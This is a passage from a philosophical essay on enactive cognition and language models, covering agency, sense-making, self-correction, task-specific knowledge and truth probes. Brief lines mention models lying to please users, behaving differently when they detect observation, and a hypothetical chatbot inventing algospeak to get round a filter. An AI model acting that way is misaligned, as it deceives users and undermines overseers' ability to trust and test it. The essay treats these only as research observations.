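The enactive view requires more for cognition than action and feedback. A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts on a room and responds to the result, but someone else chose the temperature, and the thermostat does not need a warm room to keep itself going. Pengi, Beer's agent and Astra also act and get feedback, but in Beer's simulation, catching circles counted as success only because Beer scored it that way.

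Critics are wrong to call a language model passive when it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. But an enactivist can still ask why working code should matter to the model.

Evidence for the weaker claim also doesn't support the stronger one. Held and Hein's experiment with kittens suggests that an animal has to act to learn to guide its movements by sight. It doesn't show that the animal has to be precarious, because the kittens that walked and the kittens carried in the gondola were all living animals.

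### Language as something people do

In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply the enactive view to language. They argue that inflated claims about language models assume that a language is a complete thing that can be modelled, and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language is something people do, and it is embodied, participatory and precarious. For example, a woman apologising to a friend uses her voice and face as well as her words. The friend's reaction shapes what she says next, and if the apology goes badly, she may lose the friend.

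Birhane and McGann illustrate the point with "algospeak", the words people use online to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People coined these words because they needed to discuss subjects that might get their posts deleted. A language model can also write "unalive", but it doesn't do so out of a need to be heard.

The educational technologist Stephen Downes objects that he knows of nobody who thinks language models are complete in either of these senses. He may be right, but the objection does not affect the argument from the three features. A model could cover a small part of a language or nearly all of it and still have nothing at stake in using the language.

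Of the three features, precariousness is much harder to give a machine than the other two. Engineers can put a language model in a robot, which gives it a body of some kind. A chatbot adjusts its replies to what a person says, although the person may remember the conversation for years while the network's weights stay the same.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) tries to turn embodiment, participation and precariousness into conditions that engineers can build and inspect. In its classification, language agents without bodies have only participation, robots that carry out tasks have only embodiment, and robots that converse have both. It counts an artifact as precarious if the artifact regulates the conditions of its own continued "organization, integrity, or capacity". The word "capacity" makes this condition easy to satisfy. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger regulates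 its capacity to keep cleaning, but it does not make its own battery or wheels, and most enactivists would not say that it has anything at stake.

Birhane and McGann also compare language models with aeroplanes, which don't fly the way animals do and whose engineers have different goals from zoologists. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the models as theories of how people talk. But aeroplanes do fly, so it gives no reason to deny that the models use language. Whether they do depends on whether using language is like flying, which only requires the right result, or like making a promise, which requires someone who can be held to it.

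### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask whether language models are agents. They begin with the idea they think most definitions of agency share, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They then test the models against three conditions and compare them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
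| --- | --- | --- |
| *Individuality*: the system produces or sustains itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | Not met, because people build and maintain it |
| *Normativity*: its standards come from its own need to keep going | Sugar sustains it and poison damages it | Not met, because its training goals come from outside |
| *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It steers towards the sugar | Partly met, because it mostly reacts to prompts but can also guide itself with text it has written |

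The last condition separates acting from merely benefiting. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits by his own standards but has not acted.

Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be in a language model. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

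Of their three verdicts, the one on interactional asymmetry depends most on the harness. They compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and pursues a goal using notes and photographs he leaves himself. They say that memory, planning and tools give a model more control over what happens next. Astra did far better in the harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning, which supports this claim. But better memory does not make a system produce itself or give it goals of its own, so the case against calling the models agents depends on the other two conditions.

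The argument that language models are not agents also depends on a particular theory of what a mind is. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can comfortably be called agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, as many philosophers think. They reject this theory because it counts the output of almost any system as an action, but someone who accepts it has no reason to treat the three conditions as necessary for agency.

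Barandiaran and Almendros also reject the view that a language model is just a statistical parrot. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton carries out operations without human help but does not set its own ends. ChatGPT's writing is still organised by purposes, because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and further training kept its replies within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of real agency may make the models safer, since a system that can create its own standards can also rebel.

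### The dilemma about fluent language

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models put enactivists in a difficult position. Theories of embodied and enactive cognition had long held that only a system with a living being's perspective could use language competently. One reason was the problem of relevance. If someone says "the baby is asleep" as a visitor reaches for the vacuum cleaner, the visitor knows at once which of the countless facts about babies and vacuum cleaners matters. Programmers who tried to write down such common sense as rules never covered enough cases. Enactivists argued that living beings can tell what is relevant because their needs make some things stand out.

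Language models now understand such remarks well enough to reply sensibly. So either they make sense of the world without a living body, or fluent language does not require sense-making.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* accepts the first option and calls language models a new, non-biological form of sense-maker, embodied through technology. But it is hard to say what matters to a language model. Companies withdraw models that perform badly, so in one sense a model's survival depends on what it writes. That dependence isn't enough to give the model a stake in its writing, since car makers also discontinue cars that sell badly, and cars have no stake in their own performance. To be precarious in the enactive sense, a language model would have to keep itself going by its own activity, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane.

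A defender could drop this requirement and say that sense-making is just picking out what is relevant. Language models would then qualify easily, but a spam filter might too, and the argument about cells would no longer support the conclusion. In *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, Kartasheva complains that theorists have already stretched the term over so many domains, from biology to language, that it is hard to tell where human–AI interaction belongs. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* invites enactivists to work out which parts of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. The project is reasonable, but it needs to explain what is at stake for a language model in a way that doesn't apply equally to cars.

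The other option is to deny that fluent language requires sense-making. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* warns that this would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience, because if a machine can talk without such experience, perhaps people can too. But the same result can have different causes. A pocket calculator gets sums right without a child's grasp of quantity, but this does not show that children lack it. Enactivists who choose this option can no longer infer sense-making from fluent speech alone, even in people. They can still appeal to other evidence, such as how babies take turns with their parents long before they know any words.

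Barandiaran and Almendros's account suggests a reply between the two. Perhaps fluent language requires sense-making, but by the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, a recording of a violin sonata required a violinist, although the loudspeaker cannot play the violin. This would explain how a system that has never been hungry can write well about hunger.

The comparison with a recording works less well when a model does something nobody has written down. For example, Astra won nearly all of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe training in which a model learns from another model's solutions or is rewarded for the better of several attempts. This lets the model improve with practice, which a recording cannot do. An enactivist can still trace these skills back to human text, but the more steps separate a skill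 from that text, the less the original writers' sense-making explains any particular move.

### How far reinforcement learning meets the enactive view

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more reward over time. Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, argue that reinforcement learning is closer to the enactive view than most AI is, and they compare the two on four concepts.

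For an enactivist, *experience* is continual interaction with the world, in which actions can go well or badly. A reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from pictures that people have collected and labelled. The *inseparability of action and perception* means that perceiving is a skilled activity, as O'Regan and Noë argue. Some learning systems predict the sensory effects of their actions, but most still perceive first and then act.

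*Autonomy* means that an agent organises itself and has standards that arise from its own needs. *Embodiment* means that the body shapes what an agent can perceive. For example, a cup looks graspable only to something with a hand. Rafiee and Sutton find reinforcement learning weak on both, because designers choose the reward and usually treat the body as a device for carrying out decisions.

On autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether a system can judge its own behaviour and where its standards come from.

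| Kind of system | Does it judge its own behaviour? | Source of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on labelled data | No | Labels that people supply |
| Classical planner | Only by checking whether it has reached the goal | A goal that people specify |
| Control system, such as a thermostat | Yes, by how far it is from the target now | A target that people set |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes, including by later consequences | A reward that people define |

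One of Sutton's best-known methods shows how a system can judge itself by a standard it did not choose. The learner estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation. After each action it calculates

δ = *r* + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *V* is its estimate of the reward to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot looking for its charger has an estimate of 5 in the corridor. It turns a corner, sees the charger, and its estimate rises to 8. With γ = 0.9 and no reward yet, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The result is positive, so the move went better than the robot expected, and nobody had to tell it so. But somebody decided that reaching the charger would earn a reward.

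Some researchers give a system internal rewards, such as rewards for getting better at predicting what will happen. This leaves more of the system's goals open, but Rafiee and Sutton think such rewards still don't amount to standards that come from the system's own organisation. They do not settle what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, or whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied.

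### Can a language model judge its own work?

Rafiee and Sutton say that a language model, like a classifier, cannot evaluate its own output without an outside signal. This was roughly true of many early chatbots, but it is wrong about models that companies have since trained to check their work.

In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems, review each answer and try again, without being told whether the first answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to correct itself. After that, it scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, a modest gain made without any outside feedback while it was answering.

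Companies have since made such checking a routine step that "reasoning" models take before they reply. Barandiaran and Almendros also mention this, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them.

Rafiee and Sutton could reply that the training still relied on an outside signal, since the model was rewarded for matching answers that people knew to be correct. But reinforcement learners also rely on rewards that people define, and Rafiee and Sutton do not conclude from this that such learners cannot judge their own behaviour. By the same reasoning, a language model trained to correct itself can judge its own work, even though the standard it uses came from outside. One remaining difference is that the agents Sutton favours keep learning as they act, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so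 noticing a mistake in one session does not change how it starts the next.

Enactivists can accept all this, because they object to where the standard comes from. But learning a standard from someone else cannot be the whole problem, since a student learns from her teacher what counts as a proof, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an agent can make outside norms its own. On their account, the student differs from the model because getting the proof right is part of a web of habits and plans that she maintains and that makes her who she is. It is not obvious what a language model would have to do to show that it had such a web.

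### Could any performance count against the enactive view?

Birhane and McGann say that fluent text cannot be evidence of linguistic agency, yet they describe behaviour that would show a real pressure to speak. These positions are hard to reconcile for a system that acts mainly by writing. If a chatbot invented its own algospeak to get round a filter, they could say that it had learned to do this from people, and no further text from the chatbot could prove them wrong.

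If sense-making depends on how a system keeps itself in existence, as the enactive view holds, one has to examine the system's organisation to find out whether it makes sense of anything. The fact that behavioural tests cannot settle the question is therefore not necessarily a fault in the view. A machine that kept rebuilding its own parts would be a better candidate for sense-making than a chatbot, even if it could not talk.

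But enactivists and their allies also made predictions about performance. They said open conversation and common sense depended on embodied skills that no one could put into a computer, and language models have shown otherwise. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that AI's past failures provided much of the support for the claim that AI cannot grasp relevance. If those failures were evidence for the enactive view, the later successes must count against it. An enactivist who says performance was never relevant can't cite the failures as evidence either.

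The successes of language models count most against sense-making as the enactivists' explanation of how living beings pick out what is relevant. If a system without sense-making can also pick out what is relevant, there is at least one other way to do it. Sense-making could still be how animals do it, but the theory would then be a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

An enactivist might expect a system that wants nothing to stray eventually from a long task, and this prediction is still worth testing. Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a system can complete long tasks reliably without genuine agency, and warn that small errors accumulate without supervision. If each step of a recipe has a 98% chance of going right and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A cook who wants the cake notices a piece of eggshell in the batter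 and takes it out. Barandiaran and Almendros cited ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark on which people still did better than AI systems. Astra's later scores are some evidence against the prediction, but only limited evidence, because the games clearly signal when a level is over and many long tasks don't.

### Cognition in the exchange between person and model

Some theorists avoid asking whether the model has a mind. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that intelligence is a process between people and their surroundings, including AI systems, and not a property inside a machine. He calls language models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making by responding in words rather than with a body. He grants that they fall short of full enactive engagement because they have no contact with the world through senses and movement.

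Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to write a letter of complaint to her landlord. She explains that the heating has failed, and the chatbot suggests a firm opening. She finds it too harsh, and the milder version reminds her that the boiler also failed last winter. Neither the tenant nor the chatbot had the final letter at the start. Noller would say that the thinking took place in the exchange. Johnson similarly claims that the apparent stance of a model's output belongs to the interaction and not to "any inner subject".

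Other enactivists agree that the exchange matters but describe it as lopsided. In *participatory sense-making*, two people make sense of something together, and their interaction can take a direction neither intended. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that talking with a language model is a different, "susceptive" kind of sense-making. It distinguishes between echoing a colleague's phrase, which briefly gives voice to her way of speaking, and using the phrase so often that it becomes one's own. People can presumably absorb a chatbot's phrases in the same way, although they are not taking over anyone's way of speaking. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the chatbot to a phantom. Its words are real, but the user imagines the partner, much as people imagine conversations with absent friends.

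These accounts fit the tenant's letter well, and they let enactivists explain why a chatbot is so useful without granting it a mind. But the letter does not show that the thinking happens in the exchange. The tenant has no heating, so she supplies the standards for a good letter, and someone who holds the embedded view can still call the chatbot an aid to her thinking. Noller himself notes that such an aid may also serve its maker's commercial interests, which gives the tenant a reason to watch whose purposes are shaping the letter.

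The relational view is harder to defend when nobody is talking to the model. During a run of ARC-AGI-3, Astra played against a program, and no person responded between moves. If cognition takes place in the exchange between person and model, no cognition took place while Astra worked out the rules. Noller could reply that people wrote Astra's training text, built the games and wanted the result. But the exchange would then include millions of writers who never heard of Astra, and it would be hard to say what the exchange excludes.

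## Whether a language model knows the same fact in every task

A woman who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so when asked, pick it from a list, and object if a friend says it is Sydney. The same belief explains all three responses. If a language model's beliefs are states of its network, one might expect them to be equally consistent, because the model uses the same weights to answer open and multiple-choice questions.

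*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this expectation with 230 simple facts, 46 from each of five groups: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, the cities where companies have their headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. For each fact, the model had six tasks: continue a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose the right answer from four, choose the wrong answer from two, and say whether a statement was true. Each task had ten wordings.

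Elhelo and colleagues mainly studied a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI, which made the model, publishes copies of it saved during training, called checkpoints, so the researchers could follow each fact through 105 of them.

### Two facts and two tasks

For a fact *f*, a task *t* and a wording *p*, the study's equation is

*y* = μ + α(*f*) + β(*t*) + γ(*f*, *t*) + ε(*f*, *t*, *p*)

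Here *y* is the log probability that the model gives to the right answer, adjusted for guessing, and μ is the overall average. The fact term, α, is higher for facts the model knows well, and the task term, β, is higher for easy tasks. The interaction, γ, is the effect specific to this fact in this task, and ε is the variation between wordings. Elhelo and colleagues reason that if the model draws all its answers from one store of facts, γ should be zero.

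Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the right answers:

| | Open question | Fill in the blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Capital of Australia | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Switching to the blank halves both probabilities, which lowers both logarithms by 0.69, so the interaction is zero. The model knows the French capital better and does worse on blanks, and these two effects account for all the differences between the probabilities.

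If the 0.2 were 0.6, switching to the blank would still take 0.69 off the logarithm for France, but it would add 0.41 to the one for Australia, so the interaction contrast would be 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10. Without γ, the equation's best estimate for France in the open question would be about 0.61, well below 0.8. There would also no longer be a single answer to which capital the model knows better.

### How the shares change during training

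In the real data, the interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. The table gives each term's share of the variance at some of those checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Task | Fact | Interaction | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in first stage | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| End of first stage | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| After training on long texts | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
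| First step of post-training | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Final model | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The interaction's share rises from 0.04 to 0.10 over the first stage of training. It is between 0.21 and 0.23 during post-training, the last part, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant.

If anything, the model's knowledge becomes more consistent across tasks as it learns. The interaction share rises from 0.04 to 0.23, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is fragmenting, because the shares have to add up to 1 and the task share falls sharply as the model learns to do the harder tasks. Leaving out the task share, the interaction is about a quarter of what remains both at the start (0.04 out of 0.16) and at the end (0.23 out of 0.97). Meanwhile, the fact share goes from slightly below the interaction share to one and a half times its size.

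### Is 0.23 a lot?

A share of 0.23 leaves most of the variance to other sources, and someone who thinks the network has ordinary beliefs could point this out in reply. But only some of the remaining variance is evidence of stable knowledge.

The fact share, 0.35, is the best evidence that the model's knowledge of a fact carries across tasks, because it means that the model knows some facts better than others whatever the task. (A fact with a low score everywhere could be a stable false belief, if the model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.) The task share of 0.03 means only that the tasks are about equally hard on average. The largest share, 0.39, comes from changes in wording when the fact and task stay the same, which should not matter much to someone who has a firm belief. If we average over the wordings, about 60% of the variation between facts within a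 task is common to all the tasks and 40% depends on the task, so the interaction between fact and task looks more important than it does as a 0.23 share of the total.

However, the interaction includes some things that have little to do with knowledge. With ten wordings per task, differences between wordings would produce an apparent interaction of about 0.03 even if the true one were zero. Elhelo and colleagues also wrote separate wordings for each group of facts, so an awkward set of blanks about musicians would lower 46 scores together and count as interaction. The score also depends on the first piece of the answer, and in a later experiment an older OLMo model did substantially better when the expected answer was "guitar" instead of "Guitar". If a model loses points for a capital letter in an open question but not in a multiple-choice one, it still knows what the musician plays.

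Similarly, some of the wording share may come from questions that are unclear regardless of the fact they ask about. Language models have long been sensitive to wording. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested LLaMA and Alpaca models in 1,536 set-ups. They found that the instruction that posed the question affected the answers most, and that its effect also depended most on the rest of the set-up.

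The interaction also depends on the scale, as it did with the vision networks. Without the adjustment for guessing, its share in the final model is 0.41. Even a single store can produce an interaction in log-probabilities. Suppose the network holds one fact with strength 4 and another with strength 2, and that an easy task has difficulty 1 and a hard one difficulty 3. Suppose also that the probability of a right answer is σ(strength − difficulty), much as in Epoch AI's index. The probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.73 in the easy task and 0.73 and 0.27 in the hard one. The stronger fact leads by 0.26 in log-probability in the easy task and by 1.00 in the hard one, although each fact has the same strength in both. So the significant interaction does not by itself refute a single store.

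In a second behavioural test, Elhelo and colleagues examined whether a model that can retrieve a fact in one task also retrieves it in any other task it has learned to do, as it should if there is one store. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check, the model did not do so by the expected checkpoint. The figure for a model with 32 billion weights was 50.3%. The test is strict because they count a task as learned when the model reliably retrieves a quarter of its facts, and then expect every fact the model already knows from another task to appear at once. A model that was still getting better at multiple choice would fail the test for many facts even if it had a single store.

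Facts that the model first learned to produce, for instance in open questions, usually carried over to other tasks more often than facts it first learned to pick out from alternatives. This may be because picking out an answer takes less knowledge, as when a student can recognise the right date in a list but could not have written it down.

### Separate parts for separate tasks

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside four models, using only facts that each model knew well in every task. For each fact and task, a program searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between words) with three properties:

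1. The set is *necessary*. Switching it off makes the model fail on this fact in this task.
2. It is *sufficient*. If the researchers replace "France" in the question with meaningless letters and copy in the set's activity from the original question, the model answers "Paris" again.
3. It is *specific*. Neither change has much effect on the same fact in other tasks or on other facts in the same task.

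The program found such sets throughout. For official languages in one OLMo 2 model, switching off a set lowered accuracy on the fact and task it was found for by 29% to 89%, and on anything else by at most 8%. The sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, even when the search allowed overlap.

This is better evidence than the variance shares because it doesn't depend on a scale. But the search penalised any set that affected other tasks, so it could not have found a shared store if there was one. If a library has one copy of a book and a separate lift to each reading room, disabling one lift stops the book from reaching that room but doesn't show that each room has its own copy. Elhelo and colleagues answer that disabling a lift would stop every book from reaching that room, whereas their sets affect only one fact. They say a connection that serves one fact in one task already encodes which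 fact it serves. This answers the simple version of the objection well, but a shared store could still exist alongside these specific parts, and they acknowledge that other parts of the network may contribute.

In practice, a model edited to give a company's new headquarters in open questions may still pick the old city in a multiple-choice test. When a person learns that a company has moved, we don't expect to have to correct her separately for each kind of question.

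### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Whether these results count against belief depends on what qualifies as a belief inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state should usually mark true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
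- *Coherence*: it should treat sentences with the same meaning alike, and should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the state should work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in producing its output. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

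Researchers look for beliefs inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes work badly on a language model. For example, an economist can learn what a person believes by paying her for correct bets, but money is not an incentive for a model.

Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity as a standard across subjects, whereas Elhelo and colleagues kept the subject the same and varied the task. The reason for the standard covers both, since a method that reads a model's beliefs only during true-or-false questions would be of little help in finding out what the model believes while it writes a letter. If the standard is extended to tasks, the results are evidence against a single belief state. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could keep track of the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

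The failure is not conclusive, because uniformity concerns the pattern of activity in the network, whereas the study located the neurons and attention heads that help produce that pattern. Different neurons could produce the same pattern, so researchers have to examine the pattern itself to find out whether it is the same across tasks.

### Training a truth probe

A *truth probe* is a small separate program that tries to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs as follows:

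1. They collected true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and labelled each one.
2. They gave each sentence to the model and recorded its activity at the final full stop, at one of the layers through which the model processes text. In their main model this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*.
3. They subtracted the average list from each one.
4. They fitted a list of weights, *w*, so that σ(*w* · *h*) came close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.
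5. They tested the probe on new sentences.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If each list had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *h* = (1.5, 1), the sum would be 3 − 1 = 2, and the probe would give the sentence a probability of σ(2), or 88%, of being true. The list *w* is called the *truth direction*. The probe's only input is the activity, not the sentence itself.

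A probe that scores high on new sentences of the same kind meets the accuracy standard, but it may have found something that only correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested other researchers' probes, which were over 80% accurate on plain statements. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

### Do probes carry over?

Poulis and colleagues scored a probe by the chance that it rates a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it rates every false sentence above every true one. A probe trained on sentences about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, as it would if it had learned to detect whether a city and a country go together. From the middle layers on, it scored well on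 negated sentences.

Probes transferred surprisingly well to a new subject, but much less well to sentences that needed more steps of reasoning. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on sentences about cities. A probe trained on sentences that count two cities scored 0.57 on sentences that count five, although one trained on the five-city sentences scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore did carry information about whether the longer sentences were true, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned. For harder arithmetic, even probes trained on the same kind of sum did poorly, which may only mean that models of this size, with 2 to 9 billion weights, don't know the answers.

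Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Adding the question comes close to changing the task while keeping the fact the same, so this result supports Elhelo and colleagues. But the old probe's score on simple facts fell sharply only in certain layers, so the two directions can't capture entirely separate information.

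Other recent results are also mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked some older probes by comparing them with a program that uses only the wording of a sentence. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the probes were 97% accurate and the program 49%, so the probes had picked up more than wording. But probes trained only on sentences with "larger than" were 7% accurate on sentences with "smaller than" in one model, and 55% in a bigger one. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth representations got worse under superficial changes in how a statement was presented, with every kind of probe tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between five types of truth in a model with 70 billion weights, but missed cases where the model lied to please the user. A probe trained on all the types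 of data together did well on all of them.

That last result shows that a widely applicable direction can exist even if a probe trained on one kind of sentence doesn't find it. Current models seem to meet uniformity to a fair degree for simple facts, as long as researchers choose the layer and the training sentences well. There is much less evidence of uniformity when the model has to count or calculate.

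### The case for watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. The probe results give this claim some support, since a researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model confuses a statement with its negation.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from similar states, such as *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lorry will be overloaded without believing it. Acceptances guide action and should fit together, so they could meet all four standards. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. The engineer will drop her assumption when she estimates next year's road tax, whereas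 a belief should change only in response to evidence, even if the stakes change. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must watch what a model does while they vary its instructions, its tools and what it can see of the earlier conversation.

They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had studied the fish's nervous system by applying signals to the whole body. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

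This is good advice, and easier to follow than it was in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could say that language models do no long-term planning. Models now work on software for hours, so researchers have far more behaviour to observe. But a model that acts as if something were true in every test might still only be doing what it thinks the testers want. Friedman and Duede mention that models may behave differently when they detect observation, and they don't want researchers to stop examining models' internals.

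They also doubt that probes could reveal beliefs that vary with context. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can look for such beliefs by training a probe in one context and testing it in another, as Poulis and colleagues did.

### Knowing something for one purpose and not another

People often know something in one setting but not in another. Someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" will still read "dreamt" easily. In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found that people sometimes failed to recognise a word they had studied but could produce it when given the right cue.

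Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that to explain what a person does, we have to say both what information she has and under what conditions she can get at it. The published version describes a mind by an "access table", which lists the information available for each purpose. In the example, "dreamt" would be in the row for reading but not the row for word puzzles.

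An access table with one row for each task would suit OLMo well. On this view, if people have beliefs even though their answers vary with the task, then the same variation is no reason to deny that a model has them. Those beliefs can still be states of the network. But the question "does the model know the capital of Australia?" is incomplete until someone names a task, just as "which network is better?" was incomplete until someone named a building.

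One weakness of the reply is that one can write an access table for anything, including a network that guesses. Saying that a network believes something is useful only if its behavior in one task helps predict its behavior in another. OLMo's does, judging by the fact share of 0.35 and by how often facts it had learned to produce carried over to other tasks. Whether people would do better is unknown, because Elhelo and colleagues did not test them on the same 230 facts.

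*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation for limited access, which concerns how a thinker processes representations. Someone with a single store of information might fail to answer because retrieving it takes work. The library with one book and several lifts would be an example, and the experiments on OLMo and the other models do not fully rule out this explanation.

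People can also bring their fragments together by thinking. Rayo and Elga write in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality often requires trains of thought that make a state of mind more unified. Language models seem to do something similar when they reason in writing before they answer. In one test on landmarks, switching off the parts of the network used for the task at hand lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when a model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts used for a different task, chosen to do the most damage, lowered accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on what the network has stored for other tasks.

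A person who has thought of "dreamt" once will probably get the puzzle right next time. A language model has to put its fragments together again in each new conversation, unless its makers have trained it further or its harness has saved the answer.

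## Who holds the beliefs of a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot works out the capital of Australia by reasoning, and the software around it saves the answer in a file for later conversations. The network's weights have not changed, so if anything has learned that Canberra is the capital, it seems to be the network together with the file. But some philosophers would say that the network already knew this, and others that neither the network nor the combined system knows anything.

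### The country south of Rwanda

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares two short conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a program called BOT, which gives the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew the answer.

Bob understands that Alice wants to know something, and he answers to tell her. If she doubted him, he could check his answer, ask someone else or argue the point. BOT consists of a language model and some software. The bare model takes in a sequence of words and gives each possible next word a probability. To get an answer, the software adds Alice's question to the end of a script she never sees, which introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent. The model then continues the script.

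Shanahan argues that knowing that the word "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact about twinkling for it to know. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but nobody literally thinks an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it.

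The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words need not involve knowing a fact, but not that it never does. A student who can correctly finish any sentence about African geography, including sentences she has never seen, probably knows some geography. Shanahan considers a similar reply, that training may have produced mechanisms inside the model that deserve to be called knowledge. He answers that a bare model can't check its words against anything outside its text. In his view, it makes sense to talk of belief only for the whole system, and only if it can change its mind in the light of evidence.

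Some readers took this as a theory of what beliefs are. In a sequel, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says its "natural home" is among people and other animals, who find things out and act differently as a result. The more a system resembles them in this respect, the fewer caveats a speaker needs. A word's original use is not always a good guide, since we still say that diesel ships sail. But calling something a believer leads people to expect certain behaviour from it, and it is reasonable to ask whether it will behave that way.

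### Is the pot full?

Shanahan gives the example of finding something out by going over to a pot to see whether it is full of water. Suppose a pot on a stove is empty, and several systems in turn say it is full.

A bare model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so strictly speaking it does not say anything. Given the words "The pot on the stove is", it might give "full" a probability of 30% and "empty" 10%, but these numbers are not about any particular pot. Adding "She turned it over and nothing came out" to the input would make "empty" more likely, whether or not the sentence was true. The model cannot correct itself, so someone has to change its input or its weights.

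A chatbot adds two loops to the model. The inner loop picks a word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between replies and the user's messages. The user can correct a false answer about the pot by writing "No, it's empty", and the chatbot's later replies will take this into account because the message stays in the transcript. But if the user then lies that someone has filled the pot, the chatbot will probably accept that too, because its answers depend on what the user says about the pot, regardless of what is in it.

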